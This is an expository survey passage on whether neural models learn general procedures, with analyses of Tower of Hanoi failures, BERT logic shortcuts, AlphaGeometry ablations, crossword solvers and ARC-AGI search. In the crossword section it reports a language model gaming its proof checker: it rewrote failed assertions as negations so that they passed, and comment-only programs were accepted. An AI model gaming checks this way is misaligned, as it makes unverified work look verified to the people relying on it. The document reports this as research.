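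Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit, and attributes it to models cutting their answers short unnecessarily. But a later version of *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that the first wrong move typically came at around the 40th of 255 moves with eight discs, and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten. Stopping early would explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move 40 moves in.

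Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed most of the need for long outputs by having Gemini 2.5 Pro produce only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. When two copies of it took turns, they struggled from four discs on and often moved back and forth without making progress.

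Lawsen also asked several models for a short computer program that prints the solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. The models wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to measure the accuracy precisely. They could therefore state the general procedure, which is a different ability from carrying it out move by move. They may well have memorised the program, since it is a standard programming exercise, but a memorised program still works for any number of discs.

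### How small errors add up

A solver that knows the procedure perfectly may still slip now and then. If it gets each move right with probability *p*, and the moves are independent, the chance of a perfect solution is

P(perfect) = *p*<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1</sup>

With 99.9% accuracy per move and ten discs, this is 0.999<sup>1023</sup> ≈ 0.36, so the solver would fail almost two times in three.

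| Accuracy per move | 8 discs | 10 discs | 12 discs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 7.7% | 0.003% | about 0% |
| 99.9% | 77.5% | 35.9% | 1.7% |
| 99.99% | 97.5% | 90.3% | 66.4% |

A solver that has the right procedure but makes one mistake in a thousand moves can thus be expected to score nearly zero at 12 discs. The table also shows a sharp fall that looks like a collapse, even though the solver does not change. *LEAD* (2026) cites recent work in which failures on long tasks often come from execution errors rather than an inability to plan.

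The formula shows that a model can have the procedure and still fail at large sizes, but it doesn't fit the results of Shojaee and colleagues very well. A first error at around move 40 suggests an accuracy of about 97.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only 46% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time, so its error rate must have been higher on the larger puzzle from early in the solution.

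The model may have failed on larger puzzles for at least two reasons. More discs may be harder to keep track of, which would make each step of a general procedure less reliable. The model may instead have taken a shortcut by memorising solutions to small puzzles, which are easy to find on the web, and had no dependable method for larger ones. The first explanation fits better with the model's failure to improve when given an algorithm, because a model that lacked only a method should have benefited from one.

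Errors may also depend on one another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models that do not reason before answering make more mistakes when the text they are working from contains their own earlier mistakes, and that removing this history helps. This could speed up a collapse, but it can't explain the first wrong move. Shojaee and colleagues also repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always chooses its most probable next token. It still collapsed, at eight discs. This rules out random token choice as the main cause, though a model can also make mistakes without randomness.

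A more direct test would show a model positions from the middle of a solution and ask only for the next move. A hand-written program can supply the right answers with a simple rule, which alternates between moving the smallest disc one peg in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Accumulated slips would explain a model's failures on the full puzzle if it were as accurate on positions with 12 discs as on positions with five, but not if it were much less accurate.

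In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator problem. That plan is longer than the ten-disc solution, so the collapse was not a permanent limit on length.

### Puzzles with no solution

The dispute was also about a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The first version of *The Illusion of Thinking* included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. Lawsen pointed out that these have no solution, so the models could only fail. A hand-built solver would have caught this before anyone ran a model. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat is on one of two banks, so there are at most 2<sup>13</sup> = 8,192 states to search.

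Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They added that most models had already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 crossings. By contrast, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, who used only solvable puzzles, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that held four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

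The large puzzle is easier than it looks because, when the boat holds two pairs, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, and no actor is ever separated from their agent. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, which alternate between two pairs going over and one pair coming back. With a boat that holds three people, the solver has to split pairs up and plan ahead to keep everyone safe. Solution length is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* makes the same point about planning problems, where a long plan may repeat one simple pattern and a short Blocksworld plan may involve goals that interfere with each other.

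### Logic problems from the same rules

When a model fails a long puzzle, it is hard to tell whether it lacks the procedure or made a mistake while following it. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) avoided this difficulty by using problems with a one-word answer, true or false. They kept the rules and the range of problem sizes the same and changed only how they generated the problems.

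Each problem lists some facts, some rules and a statement to prove. Suppose B and C are facts, and the rules are "A and B imply D", "B implies E" and "B and C imply F". Then E and F are provable, but D is not, because nothing establishes A. A simple program called forward chaining solves all such problems. It applies every rule whose conditions are all known facts, adds the conclusions to those facts and repeats until nothing new appears.

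Zhang and colleagues generated problems in two ways. In the rules-first method, they chose facts and rules at random and used forward chaining to find which statements were true. In the labels-first method, they decided at random which statements would be true and then chose facts and rules to match. Either method can produce any problem in the class. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on 560,000 problems from each method, minus those held back for testing. The table gives its accuracy on problems that need zero, three or six reasoning steps.

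| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

BERT was close to perfect on new problems from the same method as its training problems, but sometimes little better than chance on problems from the other method. Forward chaining gets 100% on both. Both training sets included problems with up to six steps, so BERT had trained on problems as long as the longer test problems.

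BERT was large enough to carry out the general procedure. Zhang and colleagues set its parameters by hand so that each layer performed one step of forward chaining, in effect building a rule-based solver inside the same network. This version solved every problem of up to ten steps. When trained on examples, however, BERT had learned something other than the general procedure.

BERT had partly learned to count rules. The more rules a problem has, the more ways there are to prove a statement. Among rules-first problems with 80 rules, the answer was "true" 92.7% of the time. The researchers made a balanced training set in which "true" and "false" were equally common at each number of rules up to 80. Training on this set raised BERT's accuracy on six-step labels-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%. The BERT trained on the unbalanced problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on six-step problems when the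 number of rules no longer predicted the answer.

This regularity arises because adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, whereas the artefacts in most datasets come from careless collection. Almost any natural set of logic problems will therefore contain the same regularity, though its strength depends on how the problems were chosen. Many other features also hint at the answer, including the number of facts and the average length of the rules, and these hints are harder to remove in combination. To balance the answers for problems with one particular number of facts, Zhang and colleagues would have had to generate at least 5.5 times as many problems. Also balancing them for one value of each of two other features would have raised that minimum to 55.6 times.

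More varied training did not prevent this failure either. After training on both kinds of problem, BERT scored 95.6% on new six-step problems from the same mixture, but 55.2% on problems from a slightly altered labels-first method that allowed more alternative proofs. Answers missing from training could explain T5's failures on the crossword splits, but not BERT's drop, because BERT had seen both possible answers to the logic problems hundreds of thousands of times.

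## Replacing the neural part of a combined system

Suppose a programmer combined BERT with forward chaining. BERT would suggest which rule to apply next, and the program would apply it, trying the remaining rules whenever the suggested one produced no new fact. The combination would solve every logic problem, however bad BERT's suggestions were. It would have a general procedure, but that procedure would come entirely from the programmer.

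Many real systems combine a trained network with hand-written search or rules, and a score for the whole system doesn't show how much each part contributes. Researchers can find out with a component ablation. They keep the hand-written part, replace the network's output and compare the scores:

contribution of the network = score with the network − score with the replacement

How much the network appears to contribute depends on what replaces it. If researchers remove the network and put nothing in its place, the difference in performance includes whatever the search gains from having any suggestions at all, even poor ones. Replacing the network's outputs with random values takes that gain out of the comparison. A hand-written heuristic is a harder test, because the network then has to improve on something a person could write without training data.

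### Random values in the search for independent sets

A graph is a collection of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines. An independent set is a group of vertices with no line between any two of them. If the vertices are guests and the lines join guests who dislike each other, the largest independent set is the largest group of guests in which no one dislikes anyone else. No known method quickly finds the largest independent set in every graph.

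In 2018 Li, Chen and Koltun published a search program guided by a trained network. The network gives each vertex a probability of belonging to the largest set. The program includes the most probable vertex, excludes its neighbours, and continues down the list until it reaches a vertex it has already excluded. It puts this partial solution in a queue and later repeats the process on the undecided vertices. The network produces 32 different lists of probabilities each time, so the search branches.

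The program can also use two hand-written routines from KaMIS, a conventional solver: reduction and local search. Reduction shrinks the graph by deciding which of the easy vertices belong in the set. For example, a vertex with only one neighbour can always go into the set, because replacing that neighbour with it never makes the set smaller. Local search improves a solution through small changes.

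Böther, Kißig and colleagues rebuilt the program and replaced the network's probabilities with random numbers in *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization* (2022). The table gives the average size of the sets their version found.

| Graphs | Network, no routines | Network with routines | Random values with routines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random graphs, 700–800 vertices | 37.13 | 43.90 | 44.02 |
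| SATLIB (logic problems) | 340.50 (2 of 500 graphs) | 426.25 | 426.48 |
| Vertex-cover benchmark | 37.20 | 44.35 | 44.58 |
| DIMACS challenge | 57.68 | 76.49 | 76.51 |
| Protein interactions | 269.00 (1 of 24 graphs) | 1,002.67 | 1,002.79 |

The table shows a large difference from the routines but none from the trained network. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the version with random values also had better rules for managing the queue. But Böther and colleagues concluded that random values did just as well as the network whenever reduction and local search were used. Without those routines, the network found a solution for only two of SATLIB's 500 test graphs, even though they had trained it on SATLIB graphs. KaMIS, which uses no network, solved almost all the graphs in their comparison perfectly and was faster than the tree search.

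The same test can also show that a network helps. Learning What to Defer is a solver whose network learned by trial and error instead of from solved examples. Its solutions became noticeably worse when the researchers replaced the network's output with random values. However, they ran the solver without reduction or local search, so it had no hand-written routines to make up for bad guidance.

### The two parts of AlphaGeometry

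A proof in geometry often needs a point that the problem doesn't mention. For example, to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, one can add the midpoint D of BC and compare the triangles ABD and ACD. Mathematicians call this an auxiliary construction. There are infinitely many points to choose from, and most don't help with the proof.

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a system that combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine deduces new facts from those in the problem by applying hand-written rules, such as the rule that a chord of a circle makes equal angles at other points on the circle. It also turns relations between angles or lengths into linear equations and solves them. If the engine runs out of new facts before it reaches the goal, the language model suggests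 a point to add, and the engine tries again. The engine makes all the deductions, so a bad suggestion wastes time but should never lead to a false proof.

The engine also produced the language model's training data. It derived facts from random diagrams and recorded which points each proof used that the theorem's statement didn't need. The researchers found none of their test problems among the resulting 100 million theorems, so the model couldn't have memorized the solutions.

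AlphaGeometry was tested on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Its engine solved 14 by itself, 15 with points suggested by GPT-4, 18 with points from hand-written heuristics, and 25 with AlphaGeometry's own language model. The language model therefore added 11 problems compared with the engine alone and seven compared with the engine using heuristics.

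### Wu's algebraic method

The mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published a different approach in 1978, which turns a geometry problem into equations about coordinates. In the triangle above, put B at (−1, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (*x*, *y*). The condition AB = AC becomes

(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup> + *y*<sup>2</sup> = (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup> + *y*<sup>2</sup>, which simplifies to 4*x* = 0

The midpoint of BC is (0, 0). The claim that the line from A to this midpoint is perpendicular to BC becomes 2*x* = 0, which is half of the equation above, so it must be true. Wu's method does the same for long lists of equations by eliminating one variable at a time. It also identifies which degenerate cases to exclude, such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line. It needs no auxiliary points and can in theory decide all 30 test problems, but the equations may become too large for a computer to handle.

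Trinh and colleagues credited Wu's method with solving ten of the 30 problems, with a limit of 48 hours for each. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran it on a laptop and solved 15, all but one in under five seconds. Their software could not express four of the problems, so its coverage was 26 of 30 and its accuracy on covered problems was 58%. On the 11 covered problems left unsolved, the laptop usually ran out of memory within five minutes.

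Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21 problems, seven more than the engine's 14. Adding Wu's method to the full AlphaGeometry raised the total from 25 to 27, so two of those seven were problems AlphaGeometry had not solved. The other five must be among the 11 that AlphaGeometry solved only with its language model. Wu's method, which is algebraic and dates from the 1970s, thus solved nearly half of those 11 without any learning.

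Newer software can ease the memory problem by dividing the equations into groups. For one problem from 2008, *MechGeo* (2026) replaced a single system of 16 quadratic equations in 22 variables with six systems of three equations each and two small extra ones.

### Adding points without a network

AlphaGeometry's heuristics were fixed templates, such as adding a particular midpoint whenever two other midpoints were present. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, tried two other replacements. One added random points. The other, HAGeo, calculated the diagram's coordinates and looked for points with special properties, such as a point where three lines meet or a midpoint that lies on a circle. It added up to six of these, chosen at random one after another, and ran the engine again. HAGeo solved 28 of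 the 30 problems with up to 4,096 such attempts per problem. The random-point method solved 25.

Duan and colleagues also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs relies on three points lying on a line without proving that they do, which lowers AlphaGeometry's score to 24. The faulty step is a deduction, so the mistake is in the symbolic engine, not the language model's choice of points.

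The random points matched AlphaGeometry but were used with a different engine, so both the source of the points and the engine had changed. The new engine was about 24 times faster on these problems, could handle two names for the same point, and solved 15 problems without any added points. A controlled comparison would test the language model's suggestions and the random points on the same engine, with the same number of attempts.

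Duan and colleagues came somewhat closer to this on a new set of 409 problems, choosing 2,048 attempts to make the amount of search roughly comparable.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5 to 7 | 65 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

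Above difficulty 4, AlphaGeometry solved the same number of problems as a system using random points. If the language model had learned to find points that chance would miss, it should have had an advantage on these harder problems. However, the two systems used different engines, and AlphaGeometry's search kept only 16 options at each step instead of the 512 in its original test.

A network can also help by finding the right point in fewer attempts. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 of the 30 problems when Trinh and colleagues cut its search to under 2% of the original. A fair comparison between the network and random points would require scores for both at several search sizes.

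Later networks did better, though the difference from purely symbolic methods was small. *GenesisGeo* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that a system with a neural model solved 29 of the 30 problems, while symbolic engines with a large search budget solved 26, 25 and 23. On the 409 problems, the neural system solved 278 and a symbolic engine solved 270. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) combined a language model with a symbolic solver and solved 22 of the 30, using only 100,000 training problems, a thousandth as many as AlphaGeometry.

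*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced AlphaGeometry2, which solved all 30 problems. Its engine alone solved 15. Even this system's success depended on trying many points. It solved two of 26 problems that needed auxiliary constructions when it used only the language model's most probable suggestion and no tree search. It solved nine with 32 varied suggestions.

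All the scores in the next table are for the same 30 problems.

| System | Uses a network | Solved |
|---|---|---:|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | No | 14 |
| Wu's method, as run by Sinha and colleagues | No | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine with hand-written heuristics | No | 18 |
| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine | No | 21 |
| *Euclid-Omni* | Yes | 22 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 (24 after the recount) |
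| Faster engine with random points | No | 25 |
| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry | Yes | 27 |
| HAGeo | No | 28 |
| Neural system of Zhu and colleagues | Yes | 29 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Yes | 30 |

AlphaGeometry2's better-known score of 84% comes from a different set, 50 problems that cover all the geometry at the IMO from 2000 to 2024. The original AlphaGeometry scored 54% on it. Much of this improvement may come from the hand-written formal language in which people state the problems. The old language could express 66% of them and the new one 88%. Dividing score by coverage, the old system solved 82% of the problems it could express and the new one 95%. If the newly covered problems were no harder than the rest, the old system would have scored 0.88 × 0.82 = 72% with the new language, so the wider coverage would account for about 18 of the 30 percentage points gained.

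More recent results use other sets of problems. *MechGeo* proved 43 past IMO problems in the proof-checking language Lean, 14 of them only after experts had repaired the formal statements. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), two systems reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO, each solving five problems completely. Both worked and wrote their proofs entirely in natural language, so they had no symbolic engine to separate from the network.

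### The refinement loop in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Component ablation can also show whether a network's special design matters. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which solves the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, has two brain-inspired modules, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details. An outer loop feeds the model's draft answer back into it for revision, and a learned signal determines when the loop stops.

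In August 2025, ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with a same-sized transformer, the standard design for language models. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM. The two performed equally well when answering in a single pass. HRM does more computation than a transformer with the same number of parameters, which may explain part of the gap with more passes.

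The loop mattered far more. A second pass raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes scored twice as high as one. Most of this benefit came from training with the loop. A model trained with up to 16 passes but limited to one during testing scored over 15 points more than a model trained with one. A Poggio Lab blog post reports a similar result on Sudoku, where a network that repeated a single block of eight layers did about as well as one that alternated between two blocks of four.

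These swaps show that the division into planning and detail, which HRM's developers used to explain its score, accounts for little of that score. Because the swaps replaced one neural network with another, they don't show how much of the score a hand-written program could have achieved.

### Removing the checker from a crossword system

Researchers can run the same kind of test in reverse, by keeping the neural part and removing the rules. *A Reasoning-Based Approach to Cryptic Crossword Clue Solving* describes a system in which language models propose answers and a program checks the wordplay. One of its examples is this clue:

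> Cut up over politician on the French case (7)

A model fine-tuned on Cryptonite's training clues first produces 20 candidate answers, including EXAMPLE. A second model suggests ten explanations of the wordplay for each candidate. In EXAMPLE, "cut" gives AXE, and "up" reverses it to EXA because the answer runs down the grid. "Politician" gives MP, "the French" gives LE, and "case" is the definition. A third model rewrites each explanation as a short Python program of assertions, for example that reversing AXE gives EXA. The checker tests every line and returns hints about those that fail so the model can try again.

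The checker takes its lists of indicators and abbreviations from Deits's solver, but it uses language models to judge synonyms. It can only choose among the first model's candidates, so it can't solve a clue if the answer isn't one of them.

On 200 validation clues, choosing answers by proof alone solved 14.0%. Choosing the candidate that the first model had proposed most often solved 28.0%, and combining the two methods also solved 28.0%, so the checker didn't improve the score. On the test clues, it raised the score from 25.5% to 32.5%. With 200 clues, a score of 28% has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the validation result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. But the test result alone would overstate how consistently the proofs help.

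An earlier experiment suggests why proof alone did so badly. For each of 100 clues, Andrews and Witteveen gave the system the right answer and a wrong one that fitted the definition. Depending on how they scored the proofs, the right answer was easier to prove for 38–42% of the clues, the wrong one for 3–6%, and the two tied for the rest. But a solver has to consider many wrong answers for each clue. If each of ten wrong answers had an independent 5% chance of being easier to prove than the right one, at least one would be easier 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40% of the time.

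The checker in that experiment also accepted some arguments that proved nothing. It did not require a proof to use every important word in the clue, or each line to follow from the others. A program containing only comments passed because it had no assertion that could fail. Sometimes, after a hint that an assertion had failed, the model rewrote the line to assert that the statement was false, and this passed. Andrews and Witteveen expected that a model trained to satisfy the checker would almost certainly learn to exploit such gaps. It would then have a shortcut to proofs that the checker accepts, even though people wrote the rules of proof.

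### Parts that cover for one another

Removing one part at a time can make an important part look useless when other parts can compensate for its loss. Darmok, which Chatterjee used to beat the human competitors at the 2026 *Times* championship, has several ways to reach each answer. Three language models work on individual clues and check one another, a fourth attempts the whole grid, and dictionary lookups fill the remaining gaps.

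The full system solved 461 of the 463 test clues. Removing any one of its lookup of past answers, the whole-grid model or the requirement that models agree lowered the total by one, no more than the variation between identical runs. When Chatterjee removed two of the three clue-by-clue models, the system still solved 461.

A larger test, on 1,204 clues, shows that such results can be misleading. It removed two mechanisms, here called A and B, separately and then together.

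| Clues lost | B kept | B removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| A kept | 0 | 4 |
| A removed | 5 | 99 |

With both mechanisms removed, the system lost 99 clues, although the two separate losses add up to only nine, because each mechanism could largely compensate for the absence of the other. Removing A lost five clues when B was present and 95 (99 − 4) when B was already gone, an average of 50. The same calculation for B gives (4 + 94) / 2 = 49, and the two averages add up to the full loss of 99. Economists call this way of dividing credit the Shapley value. It is hard to calculate for many components because researchers have to test every combination, and ten components have 1,024.

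Test conditions can also hide a component's value. During the championship final, the service that ran Darmok's main model slowed down, and the model timed out on 23 of the 30 clues in its first pass. The backup models supplied 17 of the final answers. An ablation run with every service working normally would not have shown that Darmok needed them.

In the tree search for independent sets, reduction and local search could likewise have made up for the random guidance and hidden the network's usefulness, so Böther and colleagues also had to test random values without these routines. On small random graphs, random values gave slightly worse sets than the trained network. On large ones, the search often found no solution with either. On graphs from Reddit, random values did better than the network. The network may therefore have learned something, but not enough to guide the search reliably.

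### Correct rules and misread inputs

In some neurosymbolic systems, which combine learning with logic, a neural network processes the input and a program then applies fixed rules to the network's output. Correct rules and correct final answers don't prove that the network interpreted the input correctly.

A combined system might be given pictures of two bits, each 0 or 1, and have to output their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The program computes exclusive-or correctly, but the network, trained using only the final answers, learns to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

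| True bits | Bits as read | Exclusive-or, true / computed | AND, true / computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

The system gets every exclusive-or right even though it misreads every bit, because flipping both bits never changes whether they match: (1 − *a*) ⊕ (1 − *b*) = *a* ⊕ *b*. More training examples of the same task would not help, since the wrong reading already fits all of them. The fault appears only when someone inspects the bits the network outputs or uses the network with another rule. With AND, which is 1 only when both bits are 1, the system gets half the cases wrong.

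Replacing the network with random bits would also fail to reveal that the network misreads every bit. Accuracy on exclusive-or would fall from 100% to 50%, which would show only that the system depends on its network.

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) call such a misreading a reasoning shortcut. In one of their examples, a system learns to add handwritten digits from only two pairs, 0 + 6 and 2 + 8. A network that reads them as 3 + 3 and 5 + 5 gets both sums right. More varied pairs would expose this error. It comes from the narrow choice of examples, whereas the shortcut in the exclusive-or example comes from a symmetry in the rule itself.

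Researchers can look for such symmetries before training a network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses a logic program to list every reading that satisfies the rules. Suppose four pictures show the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the only rules are that the first and last add up to 3, as do the middle two. Eight ways of assigning the four digits to the pictures satisfy both rules, and only one is correct. Labelling the picture of the 1 also settles the 2 and leaves two possibilities. Labelling the 0 as well leaves only the correct one. Takemura and colleagues prove that checking for shortcuts in this way is computationally hard in general, so it may not be practical for large sets of rules.

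A few labelled examples can be enough to prevent the misreading. Andolfi and Giunchiglia built a network that classifies each picture by its similarity to labelled examples, while still learning from the rules. They compared it with DeepProbLog, an established neurosymbolic system, on a handwritten-digit task prone to reasoning shortcuts. They scored how well each system recognised the digits themselves, penalising both missed digits and false identifications. DeepProbLog scored 4%, and their network scored 96% with one labelled example of each digit.

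## When search over hand-written rules solves the benchmark

In 2020 Kaggle hosted the first competition on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles, and a program with no neural network won. The winner, who competed as icecuber, had written a library of grid operations by hand, and the program tried combinations of them until one fitted the puzzle. It solved 20% of a hidden set of 100 puzzles. No deep-learning entry scored above 1%, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025).

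### Searching for a rule

Each puzzle has two or more demonstrations of an unstated rule, typically three. The solver gets two attempts at applying the rule to a new input, and every cell of the output must be right. Grids are at most 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours. Every puzzle has a different rule, but the rules need only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles solved 97% and 98% of them.

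Suppose the output in every demonstration is the largest object in the input, flipped left to right. A search program might have operations such as "keep only the largest object", "crop the grid to what remains", "flip left to right" and "replace one colour with another". It applies each operation alone to the demonstration inputs, then every sequence of two, then every sequence of three. It keeps any sequence that reproduces all the demonstration outputs exactly. Here "keep the largest object, crop, flip" would pass, and the program would apply it to the new input.

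The number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. With *k* operations there are *k*<sup>*d*</sup> sequences of length *d*, so a library of 100 operations allows 10,000 sequences of two operations, a million of three and ten billion of five. A wrong sequence will seldom match several demonstration outputs by accident, because even a ten-by-ten output can be coloured in 10<sup>100</sup> ways. But it can happen if, for example, the largest object in every demonstration is also the only red one, since "keep the red object" then fits as well as "keep the largest object".

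This kind of search is a general procedure for the puzzles it covers. It stores no answers and works on puzzles its author has never seen. Its main limit is how long a program it can find, rather than whether a suitable program exists. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) assembled a working program for each of the 400 public training puzzles, most of them from code that other people had written. A blind search would have to find such a program among billions.

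### What the 2020 entries solved together

Chollet and colleagues report that 49% of the hidden puzzles in the 2020 competition were each solved by at least one team, and that all these teams used some form of brute-force program search. They inferred that a large fraction of the benchmark was too easy to solve this way, and so gave no useful information about progress towards artificial general intelligence.

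The 49% is a combined total for many programs with different libraries, not the score of any single program. A combined entry would probably have scored less, because it would have had to choose two answers per puzzle from everything the teams had submitted without knowing which was right. The best single entry of this type later reached 40%. Some of that progress may have come from feedback, since four competitions used the same 100 puzzles and the organisers returned about 10,000 scores on them. Competitors could keep whichever changes to their libraries raised the score.

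A puzzle that yields to brute force can still be solved by understanding it. A program can solve the anagram of "earth" by checking all 120 arrangements of its letters, but a person may simply see the answer. The success of a search program therefore doesn't show how another system solved the same puzzle. It does change how much a correct answer is worth as evidence. By Bayes' rule, the strength of that evidence depends on the ratio

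P(solved | the system understands the rule) / P(solved | it does not)

When a system can test millions of programs, the two probabilities are nearly equal on an easily searched puzzle, so a correct answer is almost no evidence of understanding. People solve an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in about 30 seconds, which is too little time for such a search, so the ratio stays high for them. The organisers' inference is therefore sound for computers with a large computing budget, but not for every solver.

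Search can also use language models. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, tested them on the demonstrations and reached 42%. Chollet and colleagues estimated that a method like this would reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle. They concluded that a score reflects both the method and its computing budget, since any search does better with more computing.

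### Right grids from unintended rules

Researchers can also ask a model which rule it found. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced puzzles that use the same format but are easier for people, grouped by 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave three reasoning models 480 test grids from this benchmark. The models received each grid as an array of digits from 0 to 9, one for each colour, and had to return the output grid and the rule in words.

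The researchers then read the rules. They called a rule intended if it used the concept the puzzle was about, unintended if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit them. They applied the same standard to rules that people had written in an earlier study. The last three columns of the table divide up only the correct grids.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended or incorrect rule | Unclear or missing rule |
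|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 27.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 27.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 18.6% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 7.3% | 18.8% |

Judged only by correct grids, o3 did slightly better than people. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of test grids that a solver got right with the intended rule. That share is 55% for o3 and at least 54% for people, though it would be about 67% for people if their unclear rules matched the intended rule as often as their clear ones did.

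In one puzzle, each input is a row of colours and the output is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often, sort them by number and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the demonstrations and gave the right answer. In an invented row with the colours 2, 5, 8, both rules give 5. If the row is 5, 2, 8, the intended rule gives 2 and Claude's still gives 5.

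Many unintended rules relied on the digits in this way, although the choice of digits is arbitrary. The comparison with people is uneven here, because they saw coloured pictures and digits could not mislead them. Beger and colleagues also ran a small test of whether models depend on the digits. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "&" for 2, and gave the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation puzzles to GPT-5.2. Its scores on two runs fell from 77.2% and 80.8% to 63.2% and 67.1%. A search program whose operations only check whether two colours are the same would score the same with either encoding. As with renamed planning problems, part of the model's drop may come from symbols being harder to read.

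An unintended rule isn't always a shortcut. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini decided which cells to erase by checking whether they touched background connected to the edge of the grid. A programmer would define "outside" much the same way. Claude's rule for a puzzle about overlapping shapes is a better example of a shortcut. It identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of its surrounding box. This worked on the demonstrations and would have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, but would fail on a similar puzzle where the bottom shape was denser. The 27% for o3 therefore doesn't measure the share of its answers that came from shortcuts.

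A model might also state one rule and use another, but this is less of a worry because the researchers found that the output grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of cases. However, the rules varied between runs. When each model attempted 48 test grids three times, its rule got the same label all three times in only about 55% of cases.

Scoring by output grids can also underrate a model. When o3 received the puzzles as images and could run Python code, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the test grids but produced a correct grid for only 29.2%. It often misread the grid's size or an object's position.

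### One rule on many grids

A program that contains the right rule will solve every further test grid, so adding test grids can check a rule without interpreting a model's words. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a generator that builds new puzzles from hand-written parts, and used it to make 1,600, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It got at least one of the ten right on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%.

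As in the Tower of Hanoi, small slips could account for some of this. If a model copied each cell of a 100-cell grid with 99.9% accuracy, it would get one grid right 90% of the time but ten in a row only 37% of the time. Another experiment suggests that incomplete rules also contribute to the failures. VARC, the image-based network that learns each puzzle's rule by training on it, got all ten test grids right on 2% of the puzzles when it trained on three demonstrations of each, and on 58.3% when it trained on 24. The extra demonstrations rule out more of the wrong rules that fit the first three.

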